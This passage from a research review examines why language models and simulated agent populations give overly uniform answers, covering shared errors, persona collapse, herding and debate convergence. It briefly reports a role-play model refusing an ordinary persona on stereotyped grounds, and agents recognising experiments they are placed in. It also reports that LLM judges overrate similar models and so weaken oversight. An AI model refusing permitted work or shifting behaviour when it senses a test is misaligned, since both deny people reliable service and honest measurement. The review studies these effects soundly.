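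Preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered made them less accurate and restored almost no variety. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights, and changing the answering style won't undo it. The narrowing also limits how much repeated sampling can help. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24%, but raised the finished Think model's by only 0.4%. On questions built around popular misconceptions, every model's most common answer was less accurate than a single answer.

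### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Olmo's versions share a base model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how similar answers are across models from different companies. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, drawing 50 answers per request from each at a temperature of 1.0.

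When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and one of the closest pairs was DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from separate Chinese companies. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in product descriptions for a phone case. Jiang and colleagues also found that, for each request, the 50 answers most similar to one another came from about eight different models on average.

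In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

They also tried *min-p* sampling, which discards improbable tokens more strictly when the model is confident and is meant to allow more variety at high temperatures. With it, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. The paper, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, concludes that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another version is milder and calls training one crucial component of a broader approach.

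In a re-evaluation published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time request with 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while dozens of other comparisons appeared less often. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap.) Among 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were still not very varied. Of the 617 new answers that committed to one metaphor, 85% used the river, so two drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it a favourable topic for finding similarity.

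Their objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues had compared their pairs with answers to unrelated requests, which is a weaker baseline than different ideas in answer to the same request. Under the stricter baseline, 20% to 32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, and the original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often. The effect therefore persisted under the stricter test, and it also persisted in the newer models, which had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. The count of eight models also lacks a proper baseline. If answers carried no trace of which model wrote them, 50 answers would come from about 22 models, so the observed eight falls between complete separation and complete mixing.

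Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the inference about training. The failure of one sampling method, min-p, doesn't show that others would fail, and min-p had shown no clear benefit for variety in its own inventors' human tests. Jiang and colleagues had not tried a training remedy or a different prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new prompts, and all of them increased the spread of the answers' embeddings. Addressing the model as a poet known for startling imagery raised the number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied from 44 to 120. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the strongest prompts cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%.

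However, the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. Prompts can clearly make a model give its most common answer less often, but it is still unclear whether they produce many new ideas. The Olmo results provide some of the evidence about training that the original paper lacked, but they don't show that prompting is useless.

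Neither study had a human sample, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Studies with human samples do find that models' answers are more alike than people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) gave 500 people and 26 models from six companies the same 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were more uniform, and on some questions the models treated a matter of judgement as a fixed rule. The researchers had removed extreme human answers, which should have made the difference in uniformity look smaller. They also cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for the form of the answers.

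This matters for anyone mixing models to get a varied town. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) states, "A population simulated from several models is not several populations."

### Shared mistakes

Similar mistakes harm a panel of checkers much more than similar metaphors do. Measuring similar mistakes takes some care, because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.81 + 0.01). If each is right 50% of the time, the figure is 50%.

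Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) corrected for this and also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They tested 130 openly available models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, sorted them into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

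Models have trouble catching mistakes they share. When one Qwen model judged written answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version, which was scored with a key, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

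*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, but accurate models agreed more even when they shared neither. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

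They also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom any competent screener would have rejected, so shared error can't account for the whole gap.

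The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found a similar pattern. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

It is less certain what we can conclude about the models from these figures, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two independent models each get 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each scores 60%, so under the simple correction we would expect them to be right or wrong together on 52% of questions. The actual rate will be 70%, solely because both models do better on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

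*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, estimating the difficulty of each answer option so that a tempting wrong answer counted as a feature of the question. (Garg also worked on the Kim study.) On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some excess agreement remained, in clusters that matched the models' families and contributors better than they matched subjects such as mathematics.

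The HELM result may mean that the models are nearly independent once difficulty is accounted for. It could also mean that they are so alike that the method treats their shared weaknesses as question difficulty, which it estimates from the same models. Jo and colleagues show how this can happen. When they analyse OpenAI's models alone, the models look unrelated, but when they add other companies' models, the similarity appears. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but they didn't model difficulty for each question.

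Our three gauge readers fail together when a reading fools all of them, whether the cause is their common training or a gauge that would mislead anyone. The cause matters for the remedy, because adding a reader built quite differently would help in the first case but might not in the second.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, are less alarmed than Kim and colleagues. They tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions. Their results lie between having effectively one decision-maker and having outcomes that depend on which model evaluates a person.

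### Weighing the causes

Overlapping data is the most obvious reason why separate models agree. Patel and colleagues note that many leading models probably draw on the same collections of web pages, especially Common Crawl, a huge public archive. This overlap would give models the same candidate answers, ranked in roughly the same order, but it doesn't explain why they use so few of them. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) shows that output can be much narrower than the training data available for a task. For example, models may write only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers.

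The objective of the first training stage, predicting the next token, probably did not cause that narrowing, although Anthis and colleagues list it among the causes of sameness. It rewards a model for matching the spread of its data, and the Olmo base model's output was fairly varied. The same objective does narrow a model when the training examples are narrow, as they were when the Think models imitated two teachers.

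Raters may push models further toward the same answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, and report finding this bias in preference data. In the reward formula, suppose the three metaphors are equally good, but raters add a familiarity bonus of α ln q(y). The new probability is then proportional to q(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the old probabilities are squared and rescaled to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which is the same as running the old model at a temperature of 0.5. Agreement between two agents rises from 38% to 50%. Raters at different companies have probably read much the same things, so they would tend to give the bonus to the same answers.

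Reward models can add false distinctions of their own. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the average human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. When β is 0.25, an accidental gap of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 7.4.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, could both narrow the range of a model's answers and make different companies' models more alike. The range narrows because samples can miss rare answers. An answer with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on those samples has no example of it to learn from. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this loss of rare cases, known as model collapse, in its review of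 how language is narrowing. The Olmo comparison is the strongest evidence here that synthetic examples matter in practice. It is harder to tell whether they explain the agreement between companies' models, because companies seldom disclose what they trained on. Jiang and colleagues mention this explanation only as a possibility.

Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues included some models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

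The most plausible account is that common data gives models similar favourite answers, and post-training then strengthens those preferences. Settling this would be expensive, because it would require training several models from the start while varying the web text, the teachers and the raters one at a time. The Olmo study suggests that broader examples alone may not fix the problem. The Instruct line had more sources than the Think line and lost its variety more gradually, but it ended with slightly less of it.

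## Shared prompts, personas and information

In many simulated populations, every agent runs on the same model, so any difference between agents must come from their contexts or from random sampling. The contexts are usually very similar. In the flood town, the baker and the nurse both receive the rules, the noticeboard, the permitted actions and the answer format, which together might take 950 words. Their prompts differ only in the persona, which might add another 50.

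A short persona can still matter, because a single word such as "selfish" may move the scores a long way. Its effect depends on how large that shift is compared with the lead that the shared text already gives to one action. If the two simply add up, then for a choice between two actions at T = 1,

ln(p₁ / p₂) = shared lead + persona effect

Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow a boat. The shared text favours "lend" over "refuse" by 4 points of log-odds, a generous persona adds 1 point to that lead, and a selfish persona removes 1. Generous agents then lend the boat 99.3% of the time and selfish agents 95.3% of the time. If the shared text had favoured neither action, generous agents would have lent it 73% of the time and selfish agents 27%.

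### Many copies of one prompt

Without personas, every agent is a fresh sample from the same distribution. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran 1,000 separate sessions of the 11–20 money request game with each of eight models and compared the choices with those of 108 people. Players receive the amount they ask for, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Asking for 19 wins the bonus against someone who asks for 20, and each further step down assumes an opponent who has thought one step further. People typically chose 17, three steps down from 20, while seven of the models mostly chose 19 or 20.

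GPT-3.5 was the exception, as its choices varied more than people's, so identical prompts don't guarantee identical behaviour. The temperature was 0.5, and a temperature of 1 gave roughly the same results.

It is also a poor strategy in this game for everyone to choose the same number. If everyone asks for 19, each player gets 19, and anyone who switched to 18 would get 38. No single number is stable, so an equilibrium needs a mix of numbers that all pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19, plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20, so it averages 20 only if 5% of choices are 20. By the same reasoning, 10% must be 19, 15% must be 18, 20% must be 17 and 25% must be 16. The remaining 25% are 15, and players have no reason to go lower because asking for 14 would pay only 19 on average.

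Gao and colleagues also changed the rules so that 20 would win the bonus against 11. People moved towards 19, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. In another variant, people hardly changed their choices, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet did. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the particular numbers may no longer hold.

More recently, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, found narrow behaviour in a public goods game. Each of four players has 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A leader first contributed 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or under compulsion, and the followers responded. Wang and colleagues ran each of the six conditions three times with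 100 follower agents, and repeated the experiment with 120 people.

The agents' average contributions closely tracked people's across the six conditions (r = 0.915), but Wang and colleagues report that the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less. If that figure refers to variance, the agents' responses were typically about 4 to 17 times closer to their average than people's were to theirs. The high correlation is not evidence of realistic variety, because it compares only six pairs of averages and would be the same if all 100 agents in each condition had given that condition's average. The agents also put more weight than people did on how much the leader gave, and less on whether the leader had a choice.

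### The average persona

Wu and colleagues attribute the average persona to the first stage of training, which they argue rewards common expressions and suppresses marginal ones. But the Olmo base model's output is fairly varied, which suggests that most of the narrowing happens later, in post-training.

An agent that always does what is typical of its group can remove most of the variety even when it is right about the group. Total variance has two parts:

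Var(Y) = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose that after a flood warning, shopkeepers leave after 5 hours on average and farmers after 3. The groups are the same size, and the standard deviation within each is 2 hours. The variance is 1 between the groups and 4 within them, for a total of 5. If every agent in a simulation of the town leaves at its group's average time, the variance is 1, a fifth of the human figure. The overall average and both group averages are correct, but no agent leaves early enough to alert the others or stays long enough to be at home when the water arrives. Wu and colleagues cite an evacuation simulation much like this, in which personas produced differences between groups but individual agents took surprisingly similar paths.

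Checking only averages would miss this. In Wu and colleagues' review of 21 simulation studies, all 14 that compared their results with human behaviour checked the average. Nine of the 21 addressed questions that depend heavily on variety, such as when a population reaches a tipping point, but only four of those nine checked both the average and the variance.

### Persona collapse

One possible remedy is to give agents more detailed personas. Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, social class, hobbies and personality traits. They discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, four general-purpose and four with extra training for role-play, then played the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks: a 44-question personality test, 131 moral dilemmas, and a self-introduction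 that each persona wrote three times.

The table compares the agents' personality answers with those of 2,058 Americans. The first three measures are coverage, uniformity (the Hopkins statistic, where higher means more clumped) and complexity. "Options used" is 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers going to each of the five options, averaged over the questions. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if the answers are evenly spread. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the persona (low, neutral or high) and the agent's score. The last column is the gap between the scores of the high and low personas, in standard deviations.

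| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Options used | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
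| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight populations were more clumped than people and varied in at most about half as many independent ways. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most extreme, giving the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied and evenly spread, but they mostly didn't reflect its personas, and nearly all lay outside the human range.

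As Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' answers gained little coverage or complexity and became more clumped. Qwen3-32B's answers also broke into separate clusters when it played profiles of the 2,058 real respondents, whose own answers were evenly spread. This suggests that the mismatch with human answers isn't only due to random combinations of attributes that don't resemble the American population.

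The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them most. Xiao and colleagues compare the gaps in the last column with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups. That comparison overstates the exaggeration, because such groups aren't defined by their level of the trait. On a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by about 4 standard deviations. Five of the eight models far exceeded that figure, and two more roughly matched it.

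On the moral dilemmas, Qwen3-4B used an average of 1.2 of the five options, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas all its personas gave the same answer. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told each agent to judge as an impartial observer, which gives conservative and liberal personas a reason to set their politics aside. This task also had no human comparison. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on personality, used the widest range of answers here, so how much a model's answers vary on one task is a poor guide to how much they vary on another.

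On average, the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but politics only 57%, age 30% and social class 23%. These rates come from keyword counts, which would miss an agent that conveyed its class by describing its job. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions were the most complex, but only 17% of the variation in their style came from differences between personas. The rest was between samples of the same persona, so much of the variety was noise. HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected one accountant persona partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness seemed unlikely to suit a stable accounting career.

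Role-play training lowered coverage further in the two cases where Xiao and colleagues could compare a model with its starting point. Coverage fell from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 in Qwen3-32B to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B. Preventing Qwen3-32B from reasoning before it answered left coverage at 0.64, and the same change had not restored variety in the Olmo models either. The study included no base models and none of the leading commercial ones, so it can't show how much of the collapse comes from ordinary post-training or whether the strongest models share it.

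### The resource-sharing pilot

Answering a questionnaire has no consequences for the agent. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that this is the underlying problem. In their view, a model trained to predict text has never had anything to lose, so a population built from it lacks the conflicting interests that help to make people differ. In a pilot whose hypotheses they fixed in August 2026, they tested whether lasting consequences would change agents' behaviour.

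Each of 540 agents played in a group of four that shared a stock of materials, which partly refilled after every round. An agent could request up to 36 units per round for eight rounds. In the first condition, the prompt described payoffs that had no lasting effect. In the second, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added its requests to the reserve, lost 20 units per round, and left the game permanently if the reserve reached zero. In the third, the prompt gave only the story. To survive all eight rounds in the second condition, an agent had to request an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per round.

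Afterwards, each surviving agent stated how much it would request for each of ten possible averages of the others' requests. Downes and colleagues counted an agent as cooperative if it would request less when the others requested more, and as a free rider if it would always request the maximum.

| Model | Cooperative, no lasting payoffs | Cooperative, lasting payoffs | Insolvent, lasting payoffs |
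|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 95% | 51% | 32% |

None of the 493 agents that reached the questionnaire was a free rider, compared with about 30% of people in a well-known public goods experiment. The other 47 agents had already become insolvent by requesting too little. They didn't need the maximum to survive, but requesting it would have guaranteed their survival without harming anyone, because the software granted every request in full and the stock could never run out for good. Downes and colleagues therefore suggest that the agents followed the cooperative script in the prompt and ignored the payoffs that the software implemented.

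The agents, however, could not see the software. The prompt described a shared stock that required restraint, and an agent could have learned that restraint was pointless only by watching the stock over several rounds. A sensible person given the same description might also have held back, but no people played this version, so there are no human results to compare with the agents' results.

The agents could see their own reserves, which makes the insolvencies harder to excuse, but some fell only slightly short. The 13 insolvent Claude agents requested an average of 13.4 units, which over eight rounds leaves an agent about 3 units short. Nova's agents raised their requests during the game, but often too late. Both patterns could come from poor planning by agents that were trying to stay solvent.

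Lasting payoffs also changed what two of the three models said they would do. When others took little, Llama's agents said they would request 30 units or more without lasting payoffs but only about 18 with them, just above what they needed to survive. Nova's answers fell by 8.8 units in the same situation, and about half of its agents no longer fitted the cooperative type. Claude's answers stayed the same, but its agents departed from the cooperative pattern in the final round, when there was no future stock to protect. They raised their requests above their mid-game average by 17.7 units without lasting payoffs and by 6.0 with them.

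The claim that agents ignore payoffs is therefore too strong for Llama and Nova. It fits Claude better, except in the final round. The change in Llama and Nova is still ambiguous, because the second condition introduced new arithmetic in the prompt, a running balance and the threat of removal together. Downes and colleagues propose a control with the same arithmetic and balance but no removal. If agents behaved the same way in this control, they would be responding to the numbers in their contexts rather than to the consequences.

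The pilot is weaker evidence about uniformity. Every agent in a condition received the same prompt, with no persona, so 60 agents were close to 60 samples from one distribution. The human figure of 30% comes from a game in which players can gain by free riding, whereas the pilot gave agents nobody to exploit. The "cooperative" label could also cover agents that would request quite different amounts. Models also don't always cooperate. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study, GovSim, in which most models took too much from a shared resource, and Downes and colleagues cite another in which reasoning models became free riders.

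Agents may also recognise the experiment. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations and asked them to infer the purpose of each. The models were right 47.6% of the time. Models could identify GovSim, the design from which Downes and colleagues adapted their game. Agents that recognise a textbook dilemma about sharing may all give the answer the textbook recommends, whatever their personas. Zhou and colleagues also judged that 65.3% of the prompts steered agents too heavily, for example by telling them to show the bias under study. When they repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

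### Shared information

Agents can also act alike because they have read the same things, even if their models and prompts differ. If all 20 residents rely on one noticeboard and it is wrong, they will all be misled, whether they are agents or people.

Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, varied how much information agents shared while holding other causes fixed. The agents traded cryptocurrency against the same minute-by-minute market data, followed the same risk limits and never communicated. Each agent also retrieved documents to inform its decisions. As Song raised the share of documents that the agents had in common from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.41.

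A simple model shows why overlap has this effect. Suppose each agent forms a view by averaging n independent, equally noisy documents, and any two agents share k of them. Each average has variance σ²/n, and the covariance between two averages is kσ²/n². The correlation between their views is therefore k/n, the share of documents they have in common. In Song's experiment, the correlation between actions stayed well below 1 even when every document was shared, so something other than the documents, possibly random sampling, made the agents' actions differ.

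Perhaps more surprisingly, the correlation between agents was only 0.04 when their documents did not overlap, even though they still had the same market data and risk limits. In this setting, nearly all the agreement came from the shared documents. This counts against any general claim that agents in the same environment must act alike.

A modest correlation between individuals can have a large effect on the group. If N agents each hold a position with variance s², and any two positions have correlation c, the variance of the average position is

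s² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) c]

For 20 agents, the bracket is 0.09 when c is 0.04 and 0.44 when c is 0.41. The group's average position is then about five times as variable, although no individual is more erratic. Song found that the group's overall position became more volatile as overlap increased, while the agents' average profits did not systematically improve. Trades in a backtest can't move the recorded prices, so the experiment shows herding but can't show the crash that herding might cause in a real market.

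Sharing information is sometimes appropriate. An accurate flood warning should reach every resident, and it would be reckless to give half the town a different noticeboard just for variety. Separate sources are more useful when each one is unreliable. The gauge readers, for example, gain little from three readings of the same faulty gauge.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the persona?

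Running the same personas on different models can separate the effect of the persona from that of the model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small social network whose agents ran on five open models from different companies. They took the personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and gave each agent a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. They rotated the models among the personas, so that the same persona wrote with different models in different runs.

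They measured how many comments each agent received per post, and calculated how much of the variation the model and the persona could each explain:

| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Roytburg and Ippolito tested the predictions on agents left out of the calculation. In the four-model networks, the language model an agent ran on still explained 32% of the variation, while predictions based on the persona were less accurate than predictions made without it. Posts by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, attracted the most comments in 94% of the runs that included it. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Mistral's Magistral than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b.

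Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model matters more as the number of models in a network grows. The choice of models may explain part of this effect. Every four-model network contained both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral, the least popular. Of the ten possible pairs of models, only one contains both, and three contain neither. The four-model networks would therefore show larger differences between models even if the number of models itself had no effect.

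The comments also measure how other agents reacted to a post, which is only indirect evidence about its author's behaviour. The texts are more direct evidence. From word choice alone, a classifier identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, and which of 43 personas 33% of the time. Guessing would score 20% and 2.3%, so the personas clearly affected word choice. But when Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, the closest match 92% of the time was the same model with a different persona, rather than the same persona on another model.

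When all the agents in a simulated town run on the same model, they share that model's style, and any lasting differences between them have to come from their personas. Adding other models would make the town more varied, but the new differences would be those between companies' products, which need not resemble the differences between a baker and a nurse.

### What richer backgrounds restore

The case for personas rests mainly on giving the model much more information about each person. Anthis and colleagues warn that a bare label such as "a 40-year old Hispanic man" can lead to stereotypes, partly because the model may draw on texts about a group as well as texts by its members. They recommend long, individual backgrounds. Their main example is a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people and put each transcript into an agent's prompt. The interviews lasted two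 hours and averaged 6,491 words, according to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026).

These agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if people repeat 80% of their own answers, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. The interviews also narrowed the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups.

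High accuracy doesn't by itself show that variety has returned. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the agent's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7. A town of identical agents that always answer 4 scores 0.71. A town in which each agent gives the answer of a randomly chosen resident scores only 0.62, even though its answers vary as much as the residents' do.

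Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, using a "digital twin" of each participant built from that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. For each question, they calculated the correlation across people between the person's answer and the twin's answer. They compared the twins with agents given only 14 demographic facts and with agents given no personal information.

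| Background | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long background barely changed accuracy, but it raised the correlation by about a third over demographics alone. The share of the variation in people's answers that the agents' answers account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose by a small amount, from about 2% to about 4%. The full twins' answers still varied less than people's did. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same narrowness on questions about trust in health care, where the twins' answers clustered near the centre of the scale.

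Interviews might do better than questionnaires, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, so an agent can score well without capturing anything individual. If nearly everyone supports clean water and opposes theft, an agent with typical opinions will give answers that correlate strongly with each person's. Peng and colleagues add that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

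*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* describes a study in which adding more model-written content to personas made simulated opinions more skewed. Examples of human behaviour may be more useful. Gao and colleagues found that such examples moved models slightly closer to people's choices in the money request game. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human results matched the human distribution, but they think it had only learned to imitate those results. Centaur, a model trained on data from many human experiments, failed to match people in this game.

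A background can also affect what an agent says about itself more than what it does. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave agents different demographics and, in some cases, an explicit stance such as support for immigration. They asked each agent for its preference on a topic, then paired agents to discuss it. Agents that had stated opposite preferences rarely disagreed outright, and their conversations usually ended in neutral positions.

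## How agents become more alike by talking to each other

When agents talk, as the pairs in Mooney and colleagues' study did, each message enters another agent's context and so changes what that agent writes next.

### From one message to the next context

In round 1 of the flood-wall debate, the baker's context holds only its persona and the question. The baker writes three sentences against the wall, mainly about how a new tax would affect the price of bread. In round 2, the harness copies those sentences into the contexts of the ferryman, the nurse and the schoolteacher, next to what each of them wrote, and asks everyone what they believe now. The nurse's next words now depend partly on the baker's sentences, so the nurse is more likely to argue about the price of bread. In round 3, the harness delivers the nurse's answer to the baker, and the baker's own argument comes back as if a second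 resident had thought of it.

Talking to each other also makes the agents' contexts more alike. If 25 agents all read one another and each writes about 60 words, every agent receives the same 1,500 or so words from round 2 onwards. Their contexts then differ only in the persona and in which text the prompt labels as the agent's own.

A simple model shows how this can turn a small lead into near unanimity. Suppose an agent reads n messages, and a share s of them favour the wall. Each message for the wall adds b to the log-odds that the agent will also write in favour, and each message against subtracts b. The chance p of writing in favour is then given by

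ln[p / (1 − p)] = b n (2s − 1)

With 25 messages and b = 0.2, a split of 13 to 12 gives p = 0.55. If 55% of the agents then favour the wall, p rises to 0.62 in the next round, then to 0.77, 0.94 and 0.99. With only seven messages and the same b, the lead shrinks each round. A small lead grows only if b × n is greater than 2, where n is the number of messages each agent reads. The more messages agents read, the less each message has to influence them for a small lead to grow.

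Plotted against s, this p follows an S-shaped curve. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found the same shape when they told agents what percentage of their peers had given the opposite answer, without showing them any arguments. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini changed when a minority did. Both models are old, but the difference suggests that the same divided group could stay divided on one model and reach agreement on another.

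### What discussion adds to the loss

Fadel and colleagues ran ten-round debates of this kind with 25 agents on abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether a country's politics should move left. All the agents in a run used the same small model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). Each agent had one of eight roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and an assigned starting stance, with 12 agents on each side and one neutral. The agents read one another's reasoning but not one another's roles or stated positions.

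The team connected the agents in three ways. In the full network, every agent read every other agent. In the small-world network, the agents were arranged in a ring and read their nearest neighbours, but a few links led to random agents instead. The block network had two communities, with many links inside each and few between them. Three models, four topics and three random seeds gave 36 starting populations, and each was run in all three networks and once solo. The average variance in round 1 was 0.573.

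| Condition | Other agents read | Variance in round 10 | Average loss | Runs below solo | Runs ending on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – | – |
| Small world | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Blocks | 6.4–7.1 | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Full | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended less varied than the same agents working alone. In four of the ten exceptions, the difference was within 0.04 of zero.

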